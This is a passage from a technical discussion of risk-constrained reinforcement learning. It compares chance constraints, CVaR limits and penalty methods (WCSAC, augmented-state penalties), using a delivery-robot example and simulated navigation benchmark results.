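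*Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier method that plans ahead instead. It searches a tree of possible futures and uses a learned predictor to estimate the risk beyond the tree. A linear programme then sets the action probabilities. The predictor lets the method handle problems with millions of states, but Brázdil and colleagues accept that it also removes any formal guarantee.

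Their planner also recalculates the permitted risk after each action. Suppose a robot is allowed to fail on 1% of trips, and it meets a crowd on half of them. If the planner estimates a risk of 0.2% on an empty pavement, it can accept 1.8% in a crowd. But if the true risk on the empty pavement is 0.6%, the overall risk is 1.2%, even if the estimate for the crowd is right.

A chance constraint has no more built-in protection against errors in the failure probabilities than an average limit does. Like a flat collision penalty, it also ignores severity, so it can accept a fast pass and reject a slow one that is slightly more likely to end in a collision but would cause far less harm. Designers can count only serious injuries as failures, but if the robot can injure at most one person per trip, the chance constraint is then identical to a limit on the average number of serious injuries per trip.

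### Training with a CVaR limit

To enforce a CVaR limit, the algorithm needs an estimate of how the total cost varies from trip to trip. The *worst-case soft actor-critic* (WCSAC), which Yang and co-authors published in 2021, trains a cost critic that predicts both the mean and the variance. It treats the cost as a bell curve, which gives

CVaR = mean + (φ(z) / α) × standard deviation,

where φ is the standard bell curve and z is the point with a fraction α of the curve below it. For α = 10%, this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier according to this figure instead of the average cost.

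Injuries don't follow a bell curve, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate their CVaR. If one trip in 10,000 causes a serious injury, the standard deviation is 0.01 injuries, and the formula gives a CVaR of 0.018 for α = 10%, which is 18 times the true value of 0.001. For the worst 1 in 10,000 trips, the formula gives 0.04, which is 25 times smaller than the true value of 1.

A later version of WCSAC learns the whole cost distribution as a set of quantiles and averages those in the worst α. Yang tested both versions on an invented task where the distribution of total cost had two peaks. With α = 10%, the bell-curve version exceeded its limit and the quantile version stayed within it. Rare injuries are still a problem because almost every quantile is zero. If the critic samples quantiles at random from the worst 10%, only one sample in 1,000 falls where a 1-in-10,000 injury would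 appear.

The meaning of α also varies between papers. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for the share of worst outcomes in one formula and for the share left out in another. A reader who mistakes the first meaning for the second at α = 10% would average the worst 90% of trips instead of the worst 10%.

### What CVaR does about understated risk

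CVaR belongs to a family of *coherent* risk measures, and *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) lists duality among the family's properties. For CVaR, duality means that

CVaR = highest average cost over all models that raise no outcome's probability by more than a factor of 1/α.

An outcome here is a complete trip. The adversary can multiply the probability of any trip by at most 1/α. To make the average cost as high as possible, it does this to the highest-cost trips until their probabilities add up to one. The worst fraction α of trips then has all the probability, and the average cost is the CVaR. A CVaR limit is therefore a robust limit whose uncertainty set contains every distribution that gives no trip more than 1/α times its original probability.

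For a yes/no injury with a probability q below α, CVaR is q/α. The table applies this formula to the delivery robot, with the limit still at 0.0001 serious injuries.

| α | Understatement covered | Estimated injuries allowed per 10,000 trips | Fast trips | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | None | 1 | 18.4% | 6.73 |
| 1/2 | Twofold | 0.5 | 8.2% | 6.33 |
| 1/3 | Threefold | 0.33 | 4.8% | 6.19 |
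| 1/5 | Fivefold | 0.2 | 2.0% | 6.08 |
| 1/10 | Tenfold | 0.1 | 0% | 6.00 |

With α = 1/3, the robot stays within its original budget even if every injury is three times as likely as the designers think. The robust policy that allowed for a threefold error in fast passes alone went fast on 6.0% of trips and earned 6.24. The CVaR limit is slightly stricter because it triples the risk of slow passes too. With α = 1/10, the limit rules out fast trips, and with any smaller α, no policy meets it.

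For harm this rare, a designer could get the same protection by dividing the budget by three. That is simpler and doesn't require a critic that can predict the tail.

Whether CVaR protects against an understated risk depends on how the algorithm counts harm. Suppose a robot always takes the same route, and its risk model assigns an expected harm p̂ × h of 0.0001 to every trip. The worst third of trips then has the same estimated harm as the rest, so a CVaR limit of 0.0001 permits the route at any α. If the model understates the risk threefold, the robot's expected harm is three times the limit. CVaR covers the understatement only if the simulator generates injuries at random and the algorithm counts them, but then most batches of trips again contain no injuries.

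Errors can also multiply within a trip. Suppose an injury happens only if a child runs out and the sensor misses the child, and the designers understate both probabilities by a factor of three. The injury is then nine times as likely as estimated, and a policy trained with α = 1/3 can cause three times the permitted harm. Like a KL set, a CVaR limit does not cover any outcome with an estimated probability of zero.

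Checking a CVaR limit takes more data than checking an average. With α = 10%, only the worst ten of 100 test runs count towards the estimate. For rare injuries, the limit on q is α times the budget, so with α = 1/3 the delivery robot would need about 90,000 injury-free trips instead of 30,000.

### Evidence from simulated robots

Yang tested WCSAC on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazardous area, with a cost limit of 15. The table gives results from 300 test runs per method, 100 for each of three trained policies.

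| Limit used in training | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Average cost | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| CVaR, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

The average limit lowered the average cost but made the worst runs 2.5 times as costly as with no limit. About 99% of the total cost came from the worst tenth of runs. A CVaR limit with α = 0.1 brought the mean cost of the worst tenth under 15, but had the lowest reward in the table. Nearly all of this policy's cost also fell in its worst tenth, so its CVaR limit of 15 acted much like an average limit of 1.5. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary method with an average limit of 1.5, which might have done as well.

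*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) includes such a comparison. It first tests five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks with a budget of 25. The worst 10% of episodes cost 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, but only one of the nine combinations of algorithm and task met even the average limit. That was Constrained Policy Optimization on the easiest task, with an average cost of 19, a worst-10% cost of 139 and a reward of 2.9, compared with a reward of about 25 for the best algorithms. Because the other eight combinations exceeded the average limit, their results don't show that limiting the average is the wrong target.

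Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter approaches on navigation among many hazards, including a quantile critic with a CVaR penalty and a policy that tracks its remaining budget. As they increased the penalty on cost, the reward fell towards zero, but the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. Results were much better on simulated running tasks. On the two with the most severe tails, several methods, including ordinary multiplier training with a lower budget, brought the worst-10% cost within budget without losing most of the reward.

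A tail limit seems to work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Such episodes were common in the running tasks, but in navigation the safe episodes were either rare or earned little reward. A delivery robot would have the same problem on a street where every route passes close to people, and changing α would not create a safer route.

It is harder to tell how well other recent methods limit the worst outcomes. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) trains with a CVaR limit, but Tetteh and Fleming point out that its benchmark tables report average cost. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of a robot's undiscounted cost, which suits a budget per trip. The robot incurs a cost when it comes too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode. An early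 crash can therefore count for less than a long, close pass, unless the collision itself has a large cost. *BCPPO* (2026) keeps the limit on average cost and adds a penalty where the cost critics' estimates differ, but doesn't interpret that difference as a tail probability.

### One method for several kinds of limit

In *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues add the cost so far to the state and subtract a penalty only on trips that exceed the limit. Different penalties correspond to average, chance, CVaR and worst-case limits. For an average limit, a trip whose total cost D exceeds the limit loses λ × D. As λ grows without bound, the policy avoids every trip that could exceed the limit.

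Their "CVaR" limit caps the expected excess, E[max(0, D − limit)], rather than the average of the worst fraction α. If one trip in ten exceeds the limit by 50, the expected excess is 5, whereas the average of the worst tenth is 50 above the limit. Designers also can't set the permitted excess directly. They choose λ and learn only by training which permitted excess it corresponds to.

In a simulated traffic-merging task, the method did slightly better than WCSAC on both reward and cost. Jiang and colleagues ran no experiments with chance constraints because they knew of no existing method to compare against.

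The method loses its advantage when a single injury breaks the limit. Every trip with a serious injury then incurs the same penalty λ, as with the fixed penalty that failed for the delivery robot. Jiang and colleagues' version for discrete actions also cuts λ by 5% whenever no recent trip has exceeded the limit, and never raises it. Even a robot that always goes fast completes 99.95% of its trips without a serious injury, so λ would fall to its lower bound. If that bound is below 8,163, the penalty at which the two passes tie, the robot will end up always going fast.
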